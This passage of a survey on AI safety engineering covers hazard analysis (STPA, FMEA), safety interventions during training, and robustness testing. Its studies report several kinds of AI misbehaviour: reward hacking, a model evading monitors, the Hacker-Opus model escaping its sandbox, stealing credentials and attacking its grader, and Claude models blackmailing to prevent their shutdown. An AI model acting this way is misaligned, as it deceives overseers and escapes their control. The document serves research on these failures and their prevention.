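|---|---|---|
| Not giving the instruction | On a crowded night, the model does not mark minor injuries as able to wait, and they fill the beds | Untreated emergency |
| Giving it | The model recommends waiting for a patient who is having a heart attack | Untreated emergency |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model recommends waiting before the nurse has entered a blood pressure | Blind priority |
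| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | "Can wait" stays on the screen for three hours while the patient gets worse | Stale priority |

According to Leveson and Thomas, these four categories are provably complete, but analysts can still miss cases within them. Analysts also list an unsafe action even when a safeguard against it exists. For example, the nurse could overrule the model about the heart attack, but might be busy.

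Finally, the analysts work backward from each unsafe action to the scenarios that could cause it. The model might recommend that the heart attack patient wait because cold fingers gave a false oxygen reading, because the patient called the pain indigestion, or because the training data contained few similar patients. The analysts also look for reasons a correct instruction might have no effect. For example, the nurse may have another patient's record open when the model recommends "see now".

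Some scenarios involve no malfunction. Suppose the model is right so often that nurses gradually stop checking its advice. The model still makes only as many mistakes as the hospital agreed to accept, but nobody catches them any more.

### Turning hazards into requirements

Analysts can turn any hazard into a rule by inverting it. "A patient who needs urgent treatment is waiting for it" becomes "patients who need urgent treatment must not wait for it". That rule is too general to test a model against, so the analysts use the scenarios to make it more specific.

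The false oxygen reading suggests a requirement about noisy inputs. It is tempting to demand that small measurement errors never change the recommendation, but no useful model could comply. Wherever the model draws the line between "see now" and "can wait", some patients will fall right next to it. A one-sided requirement avoids this problem. Let $x_i$ be a patient's recorded value for measurement $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ the largest error the hospital expects in it. The model may recommend waiting only if it would also do so for every set of values $x'$ that satisfies

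$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for all } i.$$

Suppose a monitor shows a heart rate of 108 and can be off by 5, and the model would classify this patient as urgent at 110. The true rate could be as high as 113, so the model must not recommend waiting.

The other two hazards lead to requirements about when the model must defer to a person and what it must show the nurse.

| Hazard | Requirement | Test once the model exists |
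|---|---|---|
| Untreated emergency | Recommend waiting only if the advice would survive the expected measurement errors | Alter recorded measurements within those errors and look for changed advice |
| Blind priority | Make no recommendation, and refer the patient to the nurse, if a required measurement is missing or the training data included few similar patients | Delete measurements, enter unusual patients and count the recommendations the model should have withheld |
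| Stale priority | Show the age of the measurements and the main reasons for the advice, and withdraw the advice after a set time | Give nurses outdated advice in a simulation and count how often they notice |

The hospital now has a list of tests before it has a model, and it knows which hazard each test is for. But the stricter the first two requirements are, the more patients the model will mark as urgent or refer to the nurse, and overcrowding the department also leaves emergencies untreated. Analysts can identify this conflict, which the hospital must resolve, without a model, but they need a trained one to find out how many patients it affects.

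They can also change the design, as safety engineers prefer to do. The hospital could let the model move patients forward in the queue but never back. The model could then no longer send a heart attack patient to the waiting room, but it would also do less to relieve crowding.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a design for refueling ships with hydrogen that includes similar requirements. If hydrogen leaks, an AI system predicts where the gas will spread and shows operators how uncertain each forecast is. One component checks incoming data for errors, another checks for conditions unlike those in training, and the operators can overrule the system. A conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the AI. The triage plan has no equivalent automatic safeguard for a patient whom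 both the model and the nurse misjudge.

### Starting from the parts instead

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, works in the opposite direction. Analysts divide the system into components, list the ways each could fail, and trace the effects upward. For the triage system, they might consider a dead battery in a heart monitor, a lost network connection or a frozen screen.

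They then score each failure to decide which to deal with first. In the version used in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), analysts rate severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiply the three numbers. This score can be misleading, because a catastrophic failure with a 0.01 percent chance ($5 \times 1$) gets the same score as an equally detectable failure with no impact and a 50 percent chance ($1 \times 5$).

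FMEA works well for the dead battery. It is less likely to reveal the nurses' growing trust in the model, because no component has failed and FMEA considers only one cause of an effect at a time. STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show which scenario is most likely. Its diagrams also usually don't show which components are physically close, so analysts could overlook a burst pipe that floods both the triage computer and its backup. Neither method can predict which patients a trained model will assess incorrectly.

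Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA revealed all the causes that older methods did and many more, at a lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the details. Independent evidence is more mixed. Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and an older method to a car's collision avoidance system and got similar results. Teikari reviewed STPA and three older methods for the Finnish research center VTT in 2014, and reported that in some systems STPA had found faults the older methods had missed. A hospital would have good reason to use STPA together with an older method.

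### What analysts have found at AI companies

AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions for identifying hazards, but no systematic method, according to Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for a company that uses a model it does not fully trust in its own research. The hazard was that the model might leak secret code. The scenarios included these:

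- Staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown to finish important research, and the security team lacks the authority to insist.
- A command to erase the model's memory between tasks fails because of a bug, and nobody checks that the erasure worked.
- The model persuades a human reviewer to approve suspicious work, and no second person checks the reviewer's decisions.

A capability test might measure how persuasive the model is, but it would not reveal that the reviewer works without a second check or that the security team can be overruled. The analysis can also show developers which capability tests they need. For example, the plan uses a weaker model to monitor the stronger one, on the assumption that the weaker model is incapable of deception, so somebody should test that assumption.

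Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a similar case, a typical AI developer whose staff use a coding agent. They used STPA rather than FMEA because they were looking for dangers that arise between components. They found that a command to stop the agent could come too late, either because the warning reached staff slowly or because the decision had to go through a slow procedure.

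They combined STPA with two related methods. They used one to search public documents for missing responsibilities. The documents named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could restrict it, and did not say who was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. They used the other to look for ways that ordinary work could weaken good safeguards. For example, staff might add exceptions to the rules one at a time, or install a new model while the monitoring is still adjusted to the old one. Code reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code might check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

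These are plausible dangers, but nobody has shown that they occur at a real company. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, and a responsibility missing from those may exist internally. They add that other analysts would probably have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have revealed the same causes.

Mylius defends the expense of STPA partly by claiming that faults become exponentially more costly to fix the later they are found, but Menzies and colleagues found little support for this. A trial at Google is better evidence. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service, and concluded that doing the same analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgment benefits from hindsight, and Thomas, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*,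 also co-wrote the account of the trial.

### Models with no fixed use

Hazard analysis is easier in the triage example because the hospital knows what its model is for. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know this, because the same model may summarize contracts, write software and advise nurses, and the developer may discover some of its abilities only after training. An analyst therefore has little information with which to specify the circumstances that make an instruction unsafe.

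*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions of this difficulty. Safety standards expect a developer to state the system's intended use, its foreseeable misuses and its boundaries. All three are hard to define for general-purpose AI because customers adapt the model and build it into their own products.

Developers mostly respond by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. They can do this without predicting every use. But Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a stand-in for risk, and that thresholds often leave out the circumstances that turn an ability into harm. US aviation rules, by contrast, limit the risk directly. Failures that would prevent a safe landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

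One reply to the objection is to analyze each use separately. A hospital that builds its triage system on a general-purpose model can still carry out all four steps, because it has nurses, patients and a queue to study. The US standards agency NIST encourages something similar with "use-case profiles", which are guidance for particular sectors such as health care and finance. However, the hospital did not choose the training data, and the developer may not know that the hospital is using its model. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list such dependencies or divide responsibility for them, so hazards can go unnoticed where one organization's work meets another's.

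Another reply is to analyze the development process, which is much less open-ended than the model's uses. One hazard in Carlucci and colleagues' study is that the safeguards do not match the model's abilities. A developer can identify this hazard before knowing what those abilities will be. The resulting requirement is that the company detect any mismatch and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This answers much of the objection about abilities that appear after training, provided the company's tests can detect them.

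It is less clear how far this approach extends to more advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that older methods worked best on systems that did not learn or develop new abilities. Barrett and colleagues wrote prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI, but covered only a simple arrangement with one controller. They left out systems that alter their own training, and consider it an open question whether the approach would work for AI far beyond today's.

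Analyzing every use, and repeating the work whenever a model changes, would also take a lot of expert time. Language models can do some of this work. Carlucci and colleagues used one to propose scenarios, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. The hazards included a misleading system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors.

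## Safety decisions made during training

A hazard analysis gives developers a list of behaviors to prevent through the model's training data and rewards. They have usually left most of this work until late in training. They pretrained a model on a large part of the internet, including some of its worst parts, and then taught it to refuse harmful requests.

### Why later correction can be shallow

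In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues described a weakness of this approach in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Safety training often changed little beyond the first few tokens of a response. A model learned to begin its answer to a dangerous request with something like "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal followed from that opening. If a user could make the answer start with "Sure, here is how", the training did much less to stop the model from continuing.

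Companies can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. They often adapt a model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that even harmless examples can weaken refusals. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor math better could make it less safe.

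Knowledge is also hard to remove late in a model's development. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that train a model to forget a subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took public models that had been trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and compared their neurons with those of the original models. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. This is a serious problem when a model's weights are published, because anyone who has them can try to recover the knowledge.

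### Changing what the model reads

The simplest alternative is to filter the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, aiming to give open-weight models a safeguard that survives tampering. Fine-tuning can easily remove a refusal, but restoring missing knowledge requires finding the material and training the model on it. Filtering does not help, however, if a user pastes the missing material into a conversation or the model can look it up.

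Filtering too much harmful content out of training data can backfire. According to Sam and colleagues, earlier work found that models trained without any such content may understand it less well and so comply more readily with harmful requests. A developer can limit the damage a model can do by removing instructions for growing a pathogen, but a model that has never seen descriptions of abuse may fail to recognize abuse. Anthropic has studied a compromise called modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with both good and bad uses to separate parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off.

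Maini and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *Safety Pretraining*. They kept much of the information in harmful text but changed how the model encountered it:

- **Rewriting with context.** A language model rewrites a harmful passage so that it keeps the useful facts and explains the danger. For example, a recipe for a toxic gas might become an explanation of which cleaning products people should never mix.
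- **Refusals.** The most harmful passages become conversations in which someone makes a dangerous request and the assistant declines, briefly explains why and sometimes suggests something safer.
- **Warning tags.** A program inserts a special marker at random points in harmful text, with a 5 percent chance at each token. The model learns to predict this marker like any other token, so the probability it gives the marker can later serve as a warning.

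### Earlier is not always safer

Maini and colleagues used these measures from the first day of pretraining. Sam and colleagues, an overlapping group, tested whether that was the best time to start. They pretrained language models on 600 billion tokens each. The models had 1.7 billion parameters (weights), which is very small by current standards. One group received the measures from the beginning. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20 percent of pretraining (120 billion tokens) or the first 60 percent (360 billion), and then received the measures. The last group trained only on safe text throughout, as in the filtering approach.

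The models then went through the same later training, which included examples of refusals. Finally, Sam and colleagues fine-tuned them on grade-school math problems to see whether harmless training would erode their safety. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests at each stage.

They also compared two ways of generating text. In ordinary sampling, the model picks each token from the ten most likely. The other method, SafeBeam, uses the warning tags. It develops ten possible continuations at once, checks the probability the model gives to a warning tag coming next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities.

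The table shows which starting points gave the safest results.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After later safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on math | About 20% | 0% |
| Against an automated search for text that defeats refusals | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe after pretraining. With SafeBeam, starting the safety measures immediately worked best, except when an attacker was searching for weaknesses. A developer therefore needs to know how the finished model will generate text and who might attack it to choose the best schedule.

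Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a general grasp of language and the world. SafeBeam, however, depends on a strong link between harmful content and the warning marker, and they hypothesize that an early start gives that link more time to develop. In support of the second hypothesis, they found that a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when it used the internal activity of models that had started early.

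Starting early did not make the models less capable. On seven standard tests, the average score was 37.2 percent for the earliest start and between 35.6 and 36.7 percent for the others. But the models were weak, and even the best solved only 7.4 percent of the math problems, so the tests could easily have missed a loss of capability that would matter in a larger model.

Models that started earlier also trained on more of the rewritten text and refusals, so the schedules differed in more than timing. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this material did not consistently make models safer, so the amount cannot explain everything. That seems right, but a cleaner experiment would hold the amount constant. The experiment also included no model trained on ordinary unfiltered text without the safety measures, so it does not measure how much these schedules improve on common practice.

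Still, this is better evidence on late repairs than Boehm's curve, because differences from pretraining remained even after all the models received the same safety training at the end. However, the best time to act was sometimes well after the start.

### How a flawed task teaches cheating

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because the model produces the behavior that training then strengthens. Suppose a model has to write a sorting program in an RL environment that scores the result with five tests. The model could write a program that sorts any list, or one that recognizes the five test lists and prints the stored answers. Both get full marks, and if the second is easier to find, training will make it more common.

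Developers can penalize cheating when they catch it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes what happens when the monitor is imperfect. In a simple version, a passing score earns a reward of 1. An honest attempt passes with probability $h$ and a cheating attempt with probability $c$. The monitor catches a cheat with probability $d$ and then subtracts a penalty $P$. Cheating earns more on average when

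$$c - dP > h.$$

Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, honest attempts pass 30 percent of the time, and cheating attempts 95 percent. If the monitor catches a fifth of the cheating attempts and subtracts 1 from the reward for each, cheating earns 0.75 on average and honest attempts earn 0.30. With the same penalty, the monitor would have to catch more than 65 percent of cheating attempts to remove the advantage. If the task is broken and can't be solved honestly, honest attempts earn nothing and the advantage of cheating is larger.

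A larger penalty would help, but each false alarm would then do more damage to honest work. Baum worries most that $d$ may change during training. A model that gets better at evading the monitor receives more reward, so further training can make it less safe. This argument about incentives does not show how often real models learn to evade monitors, but it is a good reason to repair the task as well as improve the monitor.

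A score does not determine what a model learns from earning it, so cheating on tests may not stay confined to tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A model that cheats on programming tests might similarly learn a trick that works on those tests, or a general willingness to do whatever raises its score.

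In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took a pretrained model, used invented documents or instructions to tell it about ways to cheat, and trained it on programming environments that Anthropic used for its products. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a programming assistant, it tried to sabotage their work, including the code for the study.

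Ordinary safety training in chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the bad behavior persisted when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting" all worked better. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. Cheating with permission is less likely to teach the model that it is the sort of system that breaks rules.

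It is unclear how readily models learn to cheat during training without help. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes RL experiments on open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also given their model a head start, although a more capable model might need less help to discover the same tricks. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the wider effect outside Anthropic's environments. The title of their report, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggests that they partly succeeded.

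### Checking the tasks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of these problems at a large developer. In February 2026, staff training Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, noticed that it was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code. Some tasks had mentioned a reviewer, but the model was now writing these notes on tasks that did not. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

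Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments responsible. The loss was fairly small because staff noticed the problem quickly and had kept that copy. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company did not discover until late in training that the model tended to cheat.

By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each flag, and problems accumulated. The company also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Every environment now had to meet an agreed specification, and those that needed repairs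 had to pass a new review before they could be used again.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using for faults that included opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and incorrect settings. That is a high rate for environments in active use, but it does not measure how often the model cheated, since some faults had nothing to do with cheating and a model may never discover an exploit.

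Automated tools correctly flagged some environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the flawed environments in training. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing flags. A hazard analysis of the training process might have identified this weakness in advance, much as Mylius found a human reviewer whose decisions nobody checked.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes how the company reviewed environments before training and monitored the model's attempts during training. The review led to many repairs, but Anthropic had not measured how well it worked and knew that some bad environments had got through. Nobody knows how many flaws these checks miss. Anthropic also looked for tasks that might reward a model for gaining power or resources, and found none that worried it.

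### A model trained on 80 flawed tasks

Anthropic then ran an experiment to see what these checks might have prevented. Its researchers trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In some, a model had already cheated during a real training run, and reviewers had found the flaws in the others. Richard Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) call the resulting model Hacker-Opus in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*.

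The researchers tested Hacker-Opus in simulations based partly on incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI models attacked real computer systems during testing. In one simulation, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and used the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to its test. It also tried to take over the program that graded it. In another, it was told that it had access to the real internet and that outside systems were off limits, but it attacked one after describing it as real. It was also willing to give advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

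The same model had made no such attacks before it was trained on the flawed environments, and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the simulations. Cheating is the most likely cause, but neither comparison fully separates its effects from those of a lot of additional RL. Researchers could separate them by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training on repaired versions of the 80 environments.

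Flawed tasks also made up a much larger share of Hacker-Opus's training than they would in normal training. The researchers still consider it a plausible stand-in for a model from a company that made little effort to prevent cheating. The attacks were simulated, with another language model generating the computers' responses.

The pattern of misbehavior was narrower than in the 2025 study. Hacker-Opus misbehaved to earn a high score, and its written reasoning often showed this motive. When there was no obvious grader, or no harmful way to score higher, it seemed well behaved. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the current task. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, had attempted sabotage. Both experiments suggest that cheating can lead to wider misbehavior, but the kind of misbehavior differed between them.

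The narrower pattern is harder to detect, so it is not especially reassuring. The researchers, including Hubinger, who worked on both studies, found it very hard to tell from normal behavioral tests that Hacker-Opus had a problem. A developer who relied on those tests at the end of training could miss the problem that training had caused.

Anthropic has since suggested that better RL environments and alignment training explain why its later models behave better in tests based on the incidents. The company offers some evidence for this explanation but still calls it a hypothesis. It also expects cheating to become harder to reduce as models improve.

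### Teaching reasons as well as behavior

Because removing bad lessons does not by itself teach a model good ones, developers also use alignment training, which aims to make the model act as they intend, including in situations they did not foresee. The training cannot include every such situation, so its value depends on how well the model generalizes from it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers traced this mainly to safety training that consisted mostly of chat conversations and gave the models little practice at acting on their own. In an unfamiliar situation, a model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in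 a sabotage scenario when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

This kind of fault is hard to catch by monitoring later training, as Anthropic's risk update notes, because nothing in the later data looks wrong. The fault comes from something that data did not correct.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, kept the responses in which the AI did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows how often versions of the model then misbehaved across three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

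| Further training | Tokens used | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The AI resists a similar temptation | About 30 million | 15% |
| The AI resists and reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| The AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right behavior in situations very similar to the test had surprisingly little effect. Adding good reasons for the behavior helped much more. The most interesting result came from conversations in which a user asks for advice and the AI gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, because the AI has no temptation to resist in them. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about 1/28 as much text, and gave better results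 on a separate, broader audit.

The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehavior rate rose to 19 percent, almost as high as with no further training.

When a model is trained on scenarios close to a test, a good score on that test may be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

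Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later RL on tasks designed to teach harmlessness. This is encouraging, but RL on programming tasks that reward cheating would be a harder test, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat there.

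Other groups have tried similar ideas earlier in training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues studied how documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs affect a model trained on them. OpenAI then used documents from that study in "midtraining", a phase between pretraining and the final training. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about bad AIs made OpenAI's model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents. But the effect mostly disappeared after the model had learned to reason through problems, and it did not carry over to more realistic tests, where documents about good AIs led to much the same results as documents about bad ones.

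OpenAI describes these as early results from one model. They conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, but the two companies used different documents, models and tests, so each could be right about its own case. Developers should still not assume that good stories will have a lasting effect.

### Automating the search for better training

Kutasov and colleagues needed many attempts to find the right training data, and AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, including deception, flattering users and reward hacking. For each, it searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, trained a small model, checked the scores and tried again. The researchers rejected methods that made the model noticeably less capable.

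They measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}.$$

For example, a model that goes from 40 to 91 out of 100 has closed 85 percent of the gap, which was Claude's average result on deception. Across the ten faults, Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during its research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

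Human researchers working on deception closed 20 percent of the gap on average. The comparison with Claude's much higher result was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method for deception was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

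A further experiment resembled real development more closely. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early copy of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap with only about 2,000 training examples, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

The automated researchers sometimes cheated too. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work, or 2.4 percent. Past cheating had included fetching the test answers and reporting only favorable results. In this case the reward was a better safety score, so undetected cheating could make an unsafe training method look safe.

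*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research deliberately sabotages it. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established tests partly to reduce this danger, because a test result does not depend on whether a person finds the AI's argument convincing. This helps with faults people already know how to measure, but does little for rare or new ones that have no test. Hacker-Opus also passed many of the usual tests.

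Better alignment training has not ended serious misbehavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team now wants to trace the causes of such behavior and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. *Teaching Claude Why* also reported limits of its methods. For example, even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

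Baum suggests that the effects of alignment training may be narrow, in part because a model that can distinguish it from ordinary tasks can learn to ignore safety rules during those tasks. Hacker-Opus was somewhat like this, behaving well until it had a grader to satisfy. The obvious experiment is to give a model the best available alignment training, then a long period of RL on unrelated tasks, and test it again. Anthropic did not do this for the methods its automated researchers found, so nobody yet knows whether those improvements would last.

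## Testing with noisy and altered inputs

Once a developer has a trained model, one of the simplest tests is to change its input in a way that should make no difference. A slightly blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a model that calls it a cat has a fault, however well it does on sharp photographs. The triage hospital planned a test of this kind when it decided to alter patients' measurements within the expected error. The general procedure has five steps:

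1. Choose a change that should leave the right answer the same, such as blur, typing errors or a different order of facts.
2. Apply it to a set of test cases at rising strength and keep everything else fixed.
3. Compare the model's results on the original and altered versions.
4. Find the cause of any drop, which may be in the model, in the software that prepares its input, or in the test itself.
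5. Repair the fault and test again, using kinds of change that played no part in the repair.

The first step takes some judgment, because enough blur makes any photograph unrecognizable, and a wrong answer is then not evidence of a flaw in the model.

### Measuring the damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built it from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by writing programs that apply 15 "corruptions" to the test photographs. These include camera noise, several kinds of blur, snow, fog and the marks left by heavy file compression. Each corruption comes in five strengths, so each test photograph has 75 altered versions.

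Some corruptions do more damage than others, so they compare every model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of photographs a model gets wrong under corruption $c$ at strength $s$. The model's corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and its mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower is better.

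Suppose a new model gets 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent of photographs wrong as fog thickens, while AlexNet gets 64, 72, 80, 88 and 96 percent wrong. These rates add up to 300 and 400, so the new model's corruption error for fog is 75 percent. Suppose also that the new model gets 24 percent of clear photographs wrong and AlexNet 44 percent. Subtracting these rates at each of the five fog strengths leaves $300 - 120 = 180$ for the new model and $400 - 220 = 180$ for AlexNet. Fog raises both models' error rates by the same amount on average, so the new model's better score comes entirely from its higher accuracy on clear photographs.

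Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern in real classifiers. ResNet-50, a popular network at the time, had a mean corruption error of 76.7 percent. Years of progress since AlexNet had hardly reduced how much accuracy classifiers lost on corrupted inputs.

Scores have improved a great deal since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for the DINOv3 image model and 24.1 for its predecessor, apparently on the same scale as the earlier scores.

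These scores are now harder to interpret. The classifiers of 2019 had learned from fairly clean photographs, so artificial fog was new to them. Current models learn from billions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore created six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of unrelated smaller pictures. They tested 58 models on these, as well as 19 people in a laboratory. Many models with similar ImageNet-C scores differed widely on the new distortions. The best models still matched or beat the best person on most of them, but people did better on the strongest version of one that cuts the image into bent vertical lines.

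This suggests that the best models really have become better at handling unfamiliar images. They do not necessarily see as people do, since the models and people made mistakes on rather different pictures.

### Damage that people do not notice

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found that how bad an altered image looks to a person is often a poor guide to how hard it is for models that answer questions about images. Making an alteration stronger may therefore not make a test harder. They applied 133 alterations to the images given to 11 open models. In their main comparison of nine models, severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points on one set of questions, while mild glass blur, which looks almost harmless, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from resizing or warping the image.

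A company's software may resize every image before the model receives it. A tester who gets poor results should therefore check this software before retraining the model.

A small drop in score can also be misleading if the model was barely using the image. Saxena and colleagues checked for this by asking the same questions with no image. For the small model Qwen3-VL-4B, the most harmful alteration lowered the score by 26.3 points on a set of questions about visible things and by only 7.4 points on a set of academic questions. But the unaltered image had raised the score by 48.2 points on the questions about visible things and by only 7.1 on the academic ones. On the academic questions, the alteration therefore removed the whole benefit of the image, and the model would have done slightly better without one.

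### Typing errors, rewording and irrelevant details

Testers can misspell words in a language model's input, rephrase a question, add irrelevant facts or reorder the facts. The results vary a lot between models and tasks. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters reduced the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 90 to 70 percent on 100 grade-school math problems, even though it wrote out its reasoning. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that small open models steadily lost accuracy on a general knowledge test as typing errors increased. Their results on a much harder science test showed no clear trend, perhaps because their accuracy was already low.

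Some kinds of rewording affect accuracy much more than others. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used puzzles about which objects are in front of or behind others. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the statements, for example by turning "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A", lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2.

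The same experiments also show why testers should compare a model's answers to the original and altered versions of each question rather than rely on average scores. When the researchers added irrelevant statements, GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy hardly changed. But 14.8 percent of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6 percent went from wrong to right, so the added statements changed whether nearly three answers in ten were correct.

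More capable models handle altered inputs better, but the changes still affect them. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests in which 18 models received the same material in different orders. The best model changed its answer 13.4 percent of the time.

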